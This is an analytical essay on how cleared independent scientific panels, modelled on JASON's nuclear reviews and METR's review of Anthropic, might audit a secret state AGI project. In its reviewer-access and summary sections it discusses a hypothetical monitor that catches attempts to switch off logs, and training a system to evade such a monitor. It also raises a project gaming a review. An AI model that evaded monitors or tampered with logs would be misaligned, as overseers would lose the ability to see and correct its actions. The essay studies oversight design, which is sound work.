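Most people with that experience work for a developer. LawAI reports that the leading AI companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety, security and alignment, but it found no central database of AI security experts, and companies are reluctant to describe their own staff. University researchers are scattered across many departments. Non-profit groups such as Redwood Research, FAR.AI and METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, have the right skills but few people. CAISSI had slightly more than 20 staff when LawAI wrote. A reasonable guess is that a few hundred people in the United States who don't work for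 a developer could audit a leading system's safety tests, but no survey has counted them.

A researcher can also have ties to a developer without working for one. A professor may own shares in a company, use its research grants or hope that it will hire their students. A non-profit evaluator may need a company's goodwill to see its models early. If the panel excluded everyone with such ties, it might end up with independent members who could not follow the evidence. It would be more practical to bar people with current financial interests or recent employment at a developer, and to publish members' other ties. If a state AGI project had absorbed the companies, a former job at one of them would also be a tie to the project.

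Federal conflict-of-interest law would cover some panels better than others. Members of the Defense Science Board served as special government employees, who work for the government for only part of the year and face somewhat lighter rules than regular employees. LawAI points out that those rules do not apply in the same way to contractors. JASON works under contract, so a panel modelled on it would have to write strict rules of its own.

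Strict rules can also drive away the people the panel wants. LawAI cites guidance from MIT's lawyers telling employees that if they work substantially on a matter as a special government employee, they can't work on the same matter at MIT. LawAI suspects that the lawyers are being overcautious. Still, a professor who studies AI monitors might well refuse to review a secret monitor if doing so could prevent them from continuing their research.

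### Waiting for a clearance

A Secret clearance takes several months on average, according to LawAI. A Top Secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information", a category of intelligence with extra controls, takes at least six months and often a year or more. Investigators have to interview the applicant's family, friends, neighbours and colleagues. The government pays more than $5,000 for a first Top Secret clearance, but the delay is a much bigger problem, because the project may have replaced the system a researcher applied to examine by the time they are cleared.

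Agencies can grant an interim clearance after a first look at the paperwork. This can save several months, but some agencies restrict interim holders so tightly that the clearance is of little use. Someone who already holds a clearance may wait weeks or months for a second agency to accept it. Some agencies will overlook past drug use after several years, while others tolerate almost none. LawAI thinks this may put off recruits from Silicon Valley in particular.

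The obvious remedy is to clear scientists before the government needs their advice. LawAI proposes a national reserve of AI experts who would be vetted in advance and keep their ordinary jobs until the government called them. JASON's standing membership already works much like this. But a reserve needs regular work, because a contractor's employee keeps a clearance only while they can reasonably expect to need secret information, and must get a new one after more than 24 months without access. The agencies that assign the work therefore influence who stays eligible.

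Researchers who are not US citizens, including permanent residents, cannot hold a clearance. The government can grant some of them a limited authorisation to see particular information, but only up to the Secret level, and a state AGI project would probably classify its most important results above that.

The citizenship rule seriously reduces the pool of AI researchers who can do classified work. Many researchers at the leading companies are foreign nationals, as are a significant proportion of AI doctoral students. Safety non-profits may have more citizens, partly because they can less often afford to sponsor visas. LawAI reports that most people in the United States with doctoral-level AI training were born abroad, and it concludes that this pool is "largely ineligible" for classified work. That conclusion goes too far, because many foreign-born researchers have become citizens and can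 apply like anyone else. LawAI does not say what share the rule excludes, but it must be smaller than the share born abroad.

The pool of candidates could shrink quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 people outside the developers have the right skills. If 40% are not citizens, half of the rest have a disqualifying tie, and a third of those remaining are willing to spend a summer on the work, the panel has 20 people to choose from before vetting starts.

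Non-citizens could still help with work that involves no secrets, such as using public models to design a test that cleared colleagues then run on the secret one. This would do little for the panel's reputation abroad, because a foreign government reading the certificate would notice that everyone who saw the evidence was an American whom US officials had vetted.

### Losing a clearance

Governments can revoke the clearances they grant, and J. Robert Oppenheimer's case is the best-known example. Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and he later chaired the scientific advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead with one. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December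 1953. Its letter of charges listed his past associations with Communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in the spring of 1954. His lawyers had no clearances, so they had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority described his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as disturbing. On 29 June, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result by four votes to one.

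The commission's majority denied that it was punishing an opinion and based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations. This reasoning had some basis, since he admitted that he had lied to security officers during the war about an attempt to obtain information for the Soviet Union. But the commission had known of the episode for years and had cleared him in 1947. In 2022 the Energy Department, which inherited the commission's nuclear work, annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

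The physicist Isidor Rabi told the board that if the commission no longer wanted Oppenheimer's advice, it could have stopped asking for it. Revoking his clearance also showed every other adviser what they could lose. A panel member today would have little protection against the same treatment. Most people have something in their past that an investigator could reopen, such as a foreign friend or an old drug habit, and a member who lost their clearance after delivering an unwelcome finding would struggle to prove that the finding was the real reason. The courts would be unlikely to help, because in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court treated the decision to grant or deny a clearance as a judgement for the executive branch.

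It would help if an agency with no part in the AGI project held the panel's clearances, so that the project's managers could not start a revocation themselves. But the managers would still decide who had a need to know, and could deny a member access to the files without revoking the clearance.

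## Examining the secret evidence

Cleared scientists who have the files still have to work out whether the evidence supports the claim. Two of JASON's nuclear weapons reviews show how they do this, because enough has become public to follow the reasoning. Both dealt with objects that change slowly and that physicists understand well, advantages that a review of an AI project would not have.

### The 1995 study of nuclear testing

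In 1995 the Clinton administration was negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear test explosions but had not decided how large an explosion the treaty should allow. The United States had not tested a weapon since 1992. Some defence officials wanted to keep the right to set off explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT. The Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, asked JASON how much such tests would increase confidence in the existing weapons.

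Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, led the study. Its 14 named authors included people who had spent their careers building weapons. Seymour Sack had designed them at the Livermore laboratory, and John Richter and John Kammerdiener at Los Alamos. Robert Peurifoy had been a senior weapons engineer at Sandia, which develops the non-nuclear parts. Any good physicist can follow the theory of a bomb, but designers also remember which tests went wrong and what the team had skipped beforehand.

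*Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), the unclassified summary, explains that the panel began with the historical record. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years. The panel reviewed how each type had performed, how the laboratories had certified it and whether it showed signs of ageing.

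A modern nuclear weapon explodes in two stages. In the first, the primary, conventional explosives crush a hollow plutonium core, or pit, and start a chain reaction. The heat ignites a little hydrogen gas inside the pit, and neutrons from the burning gas make much more of the plutonium split, which designers call boosting. The primary's energy then sets off the second stage. For each weapon type, the panel looked at the "performance margin", the gap between the lowest yield it expected from the primary and the lowest yield needed to set off the second stage. It judged every margin adequate and found simple ways to widen them, such as replacing the boost gas more often.

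The panel then considered what scientists could learn from tests of different sizes. A hydronuclear test releases less energy than four pounds of TNT. To keep the yield that low, engineers have to alter the primary so drastically that the test reveals little about small changes in the real weapon. A test of up to 100 tons shows how the chain reaction starts but stops short of boosting, so the panel thought it could mislead. At about 500 tons, the boost gas ignites and begins to burn, and scientists can extrapolate to the full yield with some confidence. But if a weapon type ever developed a severe fault, certifying the repair might take a test of more than 10,000 tons.

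Drell's panel concluded that 500-ton tests could help, but that watching for ageing and widening the margins deserved higher priority. If the laboratories had to remake an ageing part by a new process in 20 years' time, a 500-ton test of the remade weapon would show whether boosting still began properly. Tests in the first few years of a treaty would improve the theory and the computer codes, but they could not show this directly, because the remade part would not exist yet. To get the full benefit, the United States would have to keep testing indefinitely, and the treaty would then only limit the size of explosions.

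Someone without a clearance can check much of this argument, since the point about remade parts is simple logic. But they have to take on trust the size of the margins and the panel's finding that past faults needing nuclear tests to resolve had come mostly from inadequate design work.

The panel also went a little beyond physics, concluding that its findings were consistent with the United States joining a permanent ban, as long as the country could withdraw to protect a "supreme national interest". It listed the assumptions behind this conclusion, including that the country would develop no new weapon designs.

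On 4 August, one day after the date on the summary, a senator quoted it out of context to support spending $50 million on hydronuclear tests, although the panel had found no persuasive case for them. The Energy Department then released the full summary. On 11 August President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on test explosions of any size.

The timing suggests that the study helped, but it is hard to say how much. Officials had been arguing about the threshold for months, and Clinton publicly cited assurances from the energy secretary and the laboratory directors. The report's low priority for small tests carries some weight because weapons veterans signed it, even though their old laboratories had an interest in testing. But the panel also endorsed a large research programme that would keep the laboratories busy without explosions.

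### The 2006 review of plutonium pits

Drell's panel relied on the laboratories to detect ageing and replace worn parts. Pits are especially difficult to replace because the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado, which had made them in large numbers, closed in 1989. They are also crucial to whether the weapon works. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*, a primary that produces too little energy can make the second stage fail completely.

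Plutonium damages itself as it decays. The main isotope in a pit has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so only about 0.3% of its atoms decay in a century. But each decay knocks a couple of thousand neighbouring atoms out of place. Most settle back, and the question is how the rest affect the metal over several decades.

Billions of dollars depended on how long pits would last. Martz and Schwartz (2003), describing the laboratories' method, called the minimum pit lifetime a key variable in planning the size and schedule of a proposed new pit factory. In early 2004, Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group opposed to new pits, asked Senator Jeff Bingaman to sponsor a law requiring an independent review. The group also asked that Congress receive an unclassified report, according to its own press release (Nuclear Watch New Mexico, 2006).

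Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore reanalysed data from old underground explosions, did laboratory experiments on plutonium and ran computer simulations of ageing primaries. Some experiments used plutonium mixed with a faster-decaying isotope, so that decades of damage built up within a few years. The classified studies took five years and covered the pits in every type of weapon, according to a news report reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2006).

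The laboratories turned this evidence into a lifetime by comparing each weapon's margin with the rate at which ageing might reduce it. As an invented example, suppose the second stage needs at least 6 units of energy and a new primary will produce at least 8, which leaves a margin of 2. If ageing removes 0.01 units a year, the margin lasts 200 years. But if the experiments can't rule out a loss of 0.02 units a year, the laboratories can only promise 100 years. The minimum lifetime therefore depends on how much the scientists know about ageing as well as on how long the metal lasts, so better measurements can lengthen it even if the pit itself hasn't changed.

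JASON reviewed the laboratories' method and evidence but did not run its own experiments. It judged that they had "a scientifically valid framework" for estimating lifetimes. It also concluded that ageing gave no cause for near-term concern about safety or reliability, and that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. The laboratories had put the minimum for most pits at 85 years. Both figures are minimums, so they don't conflict, but JASON's was a stronger claim than the laboratories had made.

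Some types fell short of 100 years. JASON said these had "clear mitigation paths", meaning changes to the weapon that the laboratories had proposed or begun making. The public did not learn which types fell short or by how much. The NNSA added that plutonium was only one concern, because a weapon's explosives also age and its metal parts can corrode.

The NNSA had been planning a weapons complex able to make 125 pits a year, partly because the accepted lifetime of a pit was 45 years. According to Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.'s Nuclear Arsenal*, the review greatly reduced the pressure to resume large-scale production.

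### The more cautious letter of 2019

JASON returned to the subject in the summer of 2019 and reported in a short letter that November. It still saw no impending problem with the stockpile. But the laboratories used computer codes to predict how old weapons would perform, and JASON now warned that the codes might not be valid for aged pits. The last American test explosion was in 1992, so the laboratories have no explosion data for pits as old as today's.

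The NNSA sent the letter to a Senate subcommittee in April 2020. Its unclassified part gave no lifetime for the pits. JASON wrote that the laboratories had not given ageing research enough priority over the previous decade and still needed to find out when ageing might cause an unacceptable loss of performance. It urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible". It noted that, even in the best case, some pits would be 80 years old before the country could replace them.

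Both opponents and supporters of new pits can quote JASON accurately, the opponents from its 2006 review and the supporters from its 2019 letter, because the two documents answered different questions. The 2006 panel judged whether the laboratories' estimates were sound on the evidence then available. In 2019 the NNSA asked whether research had reduced the uncertainty enough, and JASON could reasonably answer no without retracting the earlier figure of 100 years.

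The NNSA did more damage with the wording of another question in 2019. It asked what else would be prudent "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability", taking for granted that the capability should be built, which was the most controversial issue in the debate. JASON's advice to hurry may well have been right, but a reader who sees only the advice might think an independent panel had weighed the case for new pits from scratch, which JASON had not been asked to do.

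JASON also had much less information in 2019. It said that the laboratories had briefly presented their plan for future research, which "seemed sensible", but that a detailed assessment would need more information and technical detail. JASON was careful to acknowledge how limited its review was, and a panel on AI should be equally frank about what it has not examined. JASON's full findings went into a classified appendix, so outsiders can't tell whether they were more worrying than the letter.

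Even agreement on how long pits last would not have settled the policy. In *Physics Today*'s "Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores", Donald Cook, a former NNSA deputy administrator, said that a 100-year lifetime would still require about 40 new pits a year, because the whole stockpile would have to be refurbished within that time. The article also includes a complaint that the 2006 review left key ageing issues unresolved.

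The 2026 study has not ended the argument either. JASON found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes did not call "present" weapons performance into question. It also wanted pit production established as insurance against future problems. In Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study*, the group's director, Jay Coghlan, took the study as proof that ageing was not a valid "excuse" for new pits. A supporter of production could reply that the finding covers only "present" performance.

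### What an AI reviewer needs

A physicist who doubts a claim about plutonium can often redo the calculation. The half-life is in any textbook, and a cleared adviser with the test data can estimate on paper whether the laboratory's answer is roughly right. No equivalent calculation exists for an AI model, so someone has to run the model and see what it does.

Reviewers therefore need the model itself, in the exact version the project uses. The hypothetical monitor catches 95% of attempts to tamper with the logs. To find out whether it would catch careful attempts, reviewers would need to make the system try hard to get past it, perhaps by training a copy to do so. To measure what the system can do, they would also need a version without the safeguards that make it refuse. If the project lets them use only the ordinary version through a chat window, they have little more access than a customer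 would.

Reviewers also need a lot of computing power, because rare failures take many trials to find. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 attempts, they need about 3,000 attempts without one. For less than once in 100,000, they need about 300,000. If each attempt cost $20, the bill would rise from $60,000 to $6 million.

The reviewers would also need the project's own logs, including every attempt at a test, the test designs that the team abandoned, and the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. Without the abandoned designs, a team could try ten versions of a test and report only the one that its system passed. Drell's panel drew its evidence from decades of explosions that the laboratories had mostly carried out before anyone asked JASON about a test ban, so nobody could have arranged them to impress the panel. A state AGI project would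 be producing new evidence during the review, and could arrange it to impress the reviewers.

The reviewers should also choose some of the tests and not reveal them beforehand, so that the project can't prepare its system for them. Financial auditors pick which invoices to inspect for much the same reason.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already granted some of this access. They let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. A government that refused to give cleared scientists similar access would struggle to argue that such access was unprecedented.

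### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's later work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the closest existing parallel to a cleared panel examining a secret AI project. The secrets were commercial, so no one needed a security clearance, but the reviewers still saw a great deal that they could not publish.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what else the team received: training measurements, figures for computing power, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. In mid-October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that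 the company was giving METR researchers the same access to internal systems as employees for safety reviews.

For this assessment, however, METR worked from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. That was reasonable, because the question was about the pace of research, which METR couldn't determine by chatting with a model. But it left METR dependent on Anthropic's figures being accurate and complete. METR had conceded in 2025 that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

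On 5 November it published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Part of the evidence is public. Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounted only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.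 Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

The secret models made a difference to the result. According to Mowshowitz, one could still argue from the released models alone that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The scores of the unreleased models made that much harder to believe. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This is mildly reassuring, since reviewers who change their minds have presumably looked at the evidence.

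METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The public can check very little of this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the published text omits the reasons for thinking AI was mainly responsible. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and had not seen the full version, so even a colleague had to take the conclusion on trust.

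Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

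METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. METR still thought that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. It also admitted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions, a risk that any adviser to a secret project would run.

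Bot Mutiny describes two other problems. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had also received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. That person declined it, and METR arranged for a colleague without the conflict to review their work. METR took no payment for the assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

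The most useful thing METR did may have been to read two versions of the same document. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference between the versions mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling caused by AI.

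METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible but more reassuring than the private one, and no outsider could have noticed this without seeing both. METR had compared versions before, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts.

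Access does not seem to have made METR timid. In May 2026 METR (2026) had concluded that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected that the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. A cleared adviser could make the same criticism of a state project's survey without special equipment if the project handed over the questionnaire.

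### The Energy Department's nuclear tests

The US government has done classified testing of Anthropic's models itself. Nuclear weapons are an awkward subject for an AI company to test, because its employees can't lawfully see the classified information they need to tell which parts of a model's answer are correct.

The NNSA, part of the Energy Department, does know. In April 2024 its experts began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret setting to see whether the model would give away dangerous nuclear information. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. The classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, and the company had started using it on real conversations with Claude.

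This is a good example of translation as well as testing. The government turned some of its secret knowledge into a tool that people without clearances could use, and did so without publishing the secrets. Handing over a list of forbidden facts would have been far more dangerous.

The public still can't check how hard the original tests were or what Claude answered, but a cleared panel could. It would want to read the failed cases, find out who wrote the test conversations, and report missed dangers separately from false alarms, because the two errors have very different consequences. If ten conversations in a million were dangerous, a program that wrongly flagged even 1% of the harmless ones would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to look through them to find the ten.

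The NNSA was also testing a model that another organisation had built, so its experts had little reason to want Claude to pass. If the government ran the AGI project as well as the tests, its officials would no longer be independent of the developer, and the case for letting someone else see the results would be much stronger.

### Keeping up with new models

JASON's yearly schedule worked well for studying how plutonium pits age. JASON did the study in the summer of 2019 and finished its letter in November, and the Senate received the letter the following April. The delay of about nine months hardly mattered because the estimate was measured in decades.

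If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in nine months as it used to make in about 17. METR's review of the July models came out in November, alongside an assessment that already drew on newer models. A state AGI project with more money and computing power might move even faster.

Timing is a bigger problem than labour. Eight JASON members working through a six-week summer would supply 48 person-weeks, and METR's assessment took only about 27. But all of that work would come in the summer, while a project can train a new model at any time of year.

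It would make more sense for the panel to design its tests in the summer and leave a small cleared staff, answerable to the panel, to repeat them whenever the project trained a new model or gave an existing model more freedom. Members could return when results needed their judgement. Each certificate would have to name the model version and conditions of use that the panel had examined, and it would lapse when either changed.

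## Writing the public summary and getting it released

A panel that has examined secret evidence can reach the public only through a written text, and it controls only the first draft.

### From classified report to public text

The sponsor owns the report and decides whether to ask for an unclassified summary, unless Congress has already demanded one. The scientists draft the summary in their own words and include their own findings and recommendations. Classification reviewers then check the draft. If they reject a sentence, the scientists can offer vaguer wording, but the government makes the final decision. A summary that passes review stays private until the sponsor, or a committee of Congress that has received it, chooses to publish it.

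Outsiders can request the full report under the Freedom of Information Act, with mixed results. After a lengthy review, the NNSA released all of a March 2005 report on how to weigh a weapon's margins against the uncertainties (Federation of American Scientists, *JASON on Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties*). In August 2009 the Pentagon withheld part of a JASON study on science and technology for national security. The Department of Defense (2010) reversed this decision on appeal more than seven months later, and enclosed a memo in which a senior official put the study in context. Another request took six years, and the Department of Defense (2021) then withheld all 528 pages it had found, a decision made by its own JASON programme manager.

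Sponsors also give their own accounts of JASON's findings, which may differ by audience. In 2007 the NNSA announced JASON's review of a proposed new warhead in a press release and wrote to Congress about the review on the same day. Arms Control Wonk's *NNSA Cover Letter to Congress* (2007) called the letter "much more forthright" than the press release. The NNSA attached a statement to JASON's 2019 letter on plutonium pits that agreed with the findings and set out its own plan to reuse some old pits and replace others.

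Once a summary is released, its authors may repeat and explain what it contains. They still can't discuss the withheld parts, even to answer a critic who has read them, a restriction that mattered a great deal in 2009.

### The 2009 study of ageing warheads

The United States has introduced no new type of nuclear warhead since it stopped test explosions, so it is keeping the old ones longer than it originally planned. In 2009 officials disagreed about whether to continue the existing Life Extension Program (LEP), in which engineers replaced old parts with nearly identical ones, or to build a newly designed "Reliable Replacement Warhead". Collina's *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades* identifies Defense Secretary Robert Gates as the most prominent supporter of replacement. Gates had said that September that one or two cases would probably need new designs.

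JASON's 2007 review cast doubt on whether the laboratories could certify replacement warheads without a test explosion. A Democrat and a Republican in Congress then asked the NNSA for an "analogous" review of life extension, according to a wire story copied on the blog LANL: The Rest of the Story (*quote of day*, 2009). The NNSA agreed in March 2008 and wrote the review's questions.

JASON delivered its classified report in September 2009. The NNSA would not describe the findings, but people familiar with them soon said that the panel supported life extension, as Ploughshares Fund's *JASON Panel Offers Secret Nuclear Warhead Upkeep Recommendations* recounts. On 19 November, a House subcommittee released a four-page summary dated ten weeks earlier.

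Nearly everyone quoted the same two findings from JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009). JASON found "no evidence" that accumulated changes from ageing and refurbishment had "increased risk to certification of today's deployed nuclear warheads". It also concluded that the warheads' lifetimes "could be extended for decades, with no anticipated loss in confidence", by methods like those already in use.

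The rest of the summary is less reassuring. The military had changed its requirements for some warheads to keep them certified. JASON attributed these changes to a better understanding of how the weapons had always performed, and thought that engineers could still meet all but one of the major original requirements. It warned that the surveillance programme, which looks for age-related faults in stored weapons, was "becoming inadequate", and that the weapons complex might lose its expertise. It also found that building modern safety and security features into the nuclear part of a missile warhead would require either surplus nuclear parts from other warheads or new designs. This finding gave supporters of new warheads an argument based on safety and security rather than reliability.

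Opponents of new warheads focused on the two reassuring findings. Arms Control Wonk's *JASON LEP Study* (2009) said that warhead replacement was dead, or at least that it should be. Kristensen and Oelrich, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, read the summary as an "unambiguous rejection" of the claim that the arsenal needed replacements to stay reliable. The Obama administration wanted the Senate to ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests, and one official told Collina that the burden of proof now lay with the treaty's opponents. The Arms Control Association's *JASON Report Concludes There is No Need for New Nuclear Warheads* replaced JASON's "for decades" with "indefinitely", a much stronger claim.

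Representative Michael Turner, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had joined its Democratic chairman in a statement welcoming the summary. But Turner told Collina that the report did not inspire confidence that the country could sustain its weapons for the long term under a test ban, and cited the problems with surveillance and expertise.

The NNSA also had doubts, and it sent the summary to reporters with a statement on the front page, as Sprenger (2009) noted the same day in *Nuclear Caveat*. The NNSA endorsed the recommendations but warned that certain findings conveyed "a different perspective" without the full classified report. It did not identify those findings or explain how the perspective differed. Congressional staff told Collina that the NNSA meant faults that better surveillance might later uncover.

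If the NNSA meant that, it could have said so openly, because the summary already contained the necessary information. A finding of "no evidence" of growing risk is weaker when the inspections that would produce the evidence are getting worse. JASON reported both facts a page apart without connecting them.

### The laboratory directors' letters

On 9 December Turner asked the directors of the three weapons laboratories what they thought of JASON's report. They replied in January, and Turner published the letters on 25 March 2010, 12 days before the administration released its review of nuclear policy.

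Lugo reports in *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary* that Michael Anastasio, director of Los Alamos, generally agreed with JASON but thought people had misinterpreted some findings, especially as they appeared in the public summary. George Miller of Livermore wrote that, without the fuller discussion in the classified report, JASON's findings on how long the warheads could last understated "the challenges and risks". Turner's press release, reproduced in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Labs Strike Back at Efforts to Halt Nuclear Warhead Innovation* (2010), also quoted a warning that the available remedies for ageing were "reaching their limits". Turner took this to mean that current methods could not sustain the weapons for decades, which would directly contradict JASON.

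The third director, Thomas Hunter, ran Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts. Hunter (2010) complained that JASON had stated its findings as if they applied to the entire warhead, when it had concentrated on the nuclear explosive package. Hunter wrote that ageing did reduce confidence in the other parts, and that the stockpile would not last for decades without modern replacements. Hunter also worried about the word "certification", which implies that a weapon meets specified requirements. If the military relaxes a requirement, a warhead can stay certified without performing as its designers promised.

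Readers without clearance could not settle most of this. Miller's complaint was about the difference between a four-page summary and a secret report, so only someone who had read both could tell whether the summary was misleading. Neither Miller nor JASON could publish passages from the report to support their case. The underlying evidence, including the margins of each type of warhead, was also secret.

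Critics who couldn't judge the evidence questioned the directors' motives. The Arms Control Association's *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report* argued that none of the letters contradicted JASON's main finding and that the directors wanted more money for their laboratories. Greg Mello of the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against new warheads, accused Anastasio and Miller of lobbying. The group objected in a press release that the two letters mixed policy preferences with technical observations so thoroughly that nobody could separate them. The directors did have an interest, since their laboratories would do the work on any new design. But they were also responsible for the weapons and had read the classified report, so it would be rash to dismiss their warning because of that interest alone.

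Hunter's complaint is easier to check. In a footnote, JASON defined "warhead" to include the non-nuclear components, so it was claiming that its findings covered the whole weapon. Only people who can read the full report can judge whether JASON had studied those components closely enough to support that claim. Even the Los Alamos Study Group accepted Hunter's letter as a straightforward clarification. Hunter also quoted a sentence from JASON's report about the inefficiency of occasional small production runs. The public summary omits that sentence, though security rules evidently did not require JASON to leave it out.

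The political argument cooled while the technical dispute was still unresolved. In April the three directors said that the administration's new policy, which allowed refurbishment, reuse and replacement, left them with "an acceptable level of risk". In July they testified to the Senate alongside Roy Schwitters, the physicist who had led JASON's study. Kramer (2010), in *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work*, reports that Schwitters defended the policy against ten former directors who thought it too restrictive. He added that the work under way on one missile warhead already combined all three approaches. A JASON member could therefore argue about policy in public using unclassified examples, but Schwitters could not have answered Miller by quoting the classified pages.

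### What a faithful summary has to keep

A faithful summary has to state what the review covered. JASON could have prevented most of Hunter's objection with one sentence about which parts of the warhead it had examined and how thoroughly. For an AI system, the summary should list the version and conditions the panel examined and the kinds of failure it looked for.

The public summary also has to convey how confident the panel is and the reasons for any doubt. If it reports "no evidence of a problem", readers need to know how long the panel searched and how good its instruments were. It should also give numbers where the panel has them. JASON's phrase "for decades" could mean 20 years or 60, which made it easier for others to exaggerate its meaning.

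The summary should also report disagreement. JASON's 2009 summary doesn't say whether the panel's members all agreed. The public learned that the laboratories disagreed with the panel four months later, from a politician who chose the date. Publishing the laboratory directors' objections with the summary, followed by JASON's reply, would have been fairer to everyone.

Readers need to know what officials removed and whether it matters. The NNSA's caveat is a poor model because it cast doubt on findings without specifying which ones or in which direction they might be wrong. METR's right to disclose whether its findings at Anthropic depended on redacted material is a better model. A panel could go further and state whether the missing evidence would make a reader more or less worried.

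For the hypothetical monitor with the 95% catch rate, a summary along these lines would do:

> The panel examined version 3 of the monitor in April. The monitor caught 380 of 400 attempts to switch off the logs, so its true success rate against similar attempts is probably between 92% and 97%. Project staff wrote all the attempts. Nobody has tested the monitor against a system trained to evade it, so the panel can give no figure for that case. Two of the nine members think the 400 attempts were too alike to support even the 92% to 97% range. Project staff disagree, and their reply is attached. Reviewers removed one paragraph on how the monitor works. The removed paragraph would not change any member's conclusion.

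This text reveals little about the AI system itself. Security officials might still want to cut the sentence about the missing test, since it points to a possible weakness. The remaining text would be accurate but badly misleading, because most readers would assume the 95% figure covered determined attempts. The panel should refuse to sign that version.

An inexpensive way to check the public version would be to give it to a cleared scientist who had no part in the review. The scientist would write down their conclusions, then read the classified report and note which conclusions changed. Readers in 2009 would have learned more from a published note of the result than from the NNSA's caveat.

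### The laser guide star

A panel may also want to release a method, which readers can check for themselves. JASON's best-known example is the laser guide star, which stayed secret for nine years.

Moving air bends starlight and blurs the image in a telescope on the ground. Adaptive optics corrects this by measuring the distortion in the light from a bright star and bending a flexible mirror to cancel it, about a thousand times a second. But the star has to be very close to whatever the astronomer wants to see. At visible wavelengths, less than 1% of the sky has a suitable star, according to Physics Today's *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992).

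A laser can create an artificial star wherever the telescope is pointing. Julius Feinleib, of the company Adaptive Optics Associates, suggested this in a classified proposal to the Pentagon's research agency in 1981, before JASON had the idea. His laser would light up the air a few kilometres overhead. But light from such a low point spreads out in a cone on its way down, so it passes through different air from the nearly parallel rays of a real star. Doubling the telescope's diameter roughly triples the resulting error.

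In a secret 1982 JASON report, the physicist Will Happer proposed solving this by aiming a yellow laser at a thin layer of sodium atoms about 90 kilometres up. The atoms glow when the laser has exactly the right wavelength, creating a spot far above nearly all the turbulence. The spot is more than 10,000 times brighter than the one Feinleib's method would produce at that height with the same laser power.

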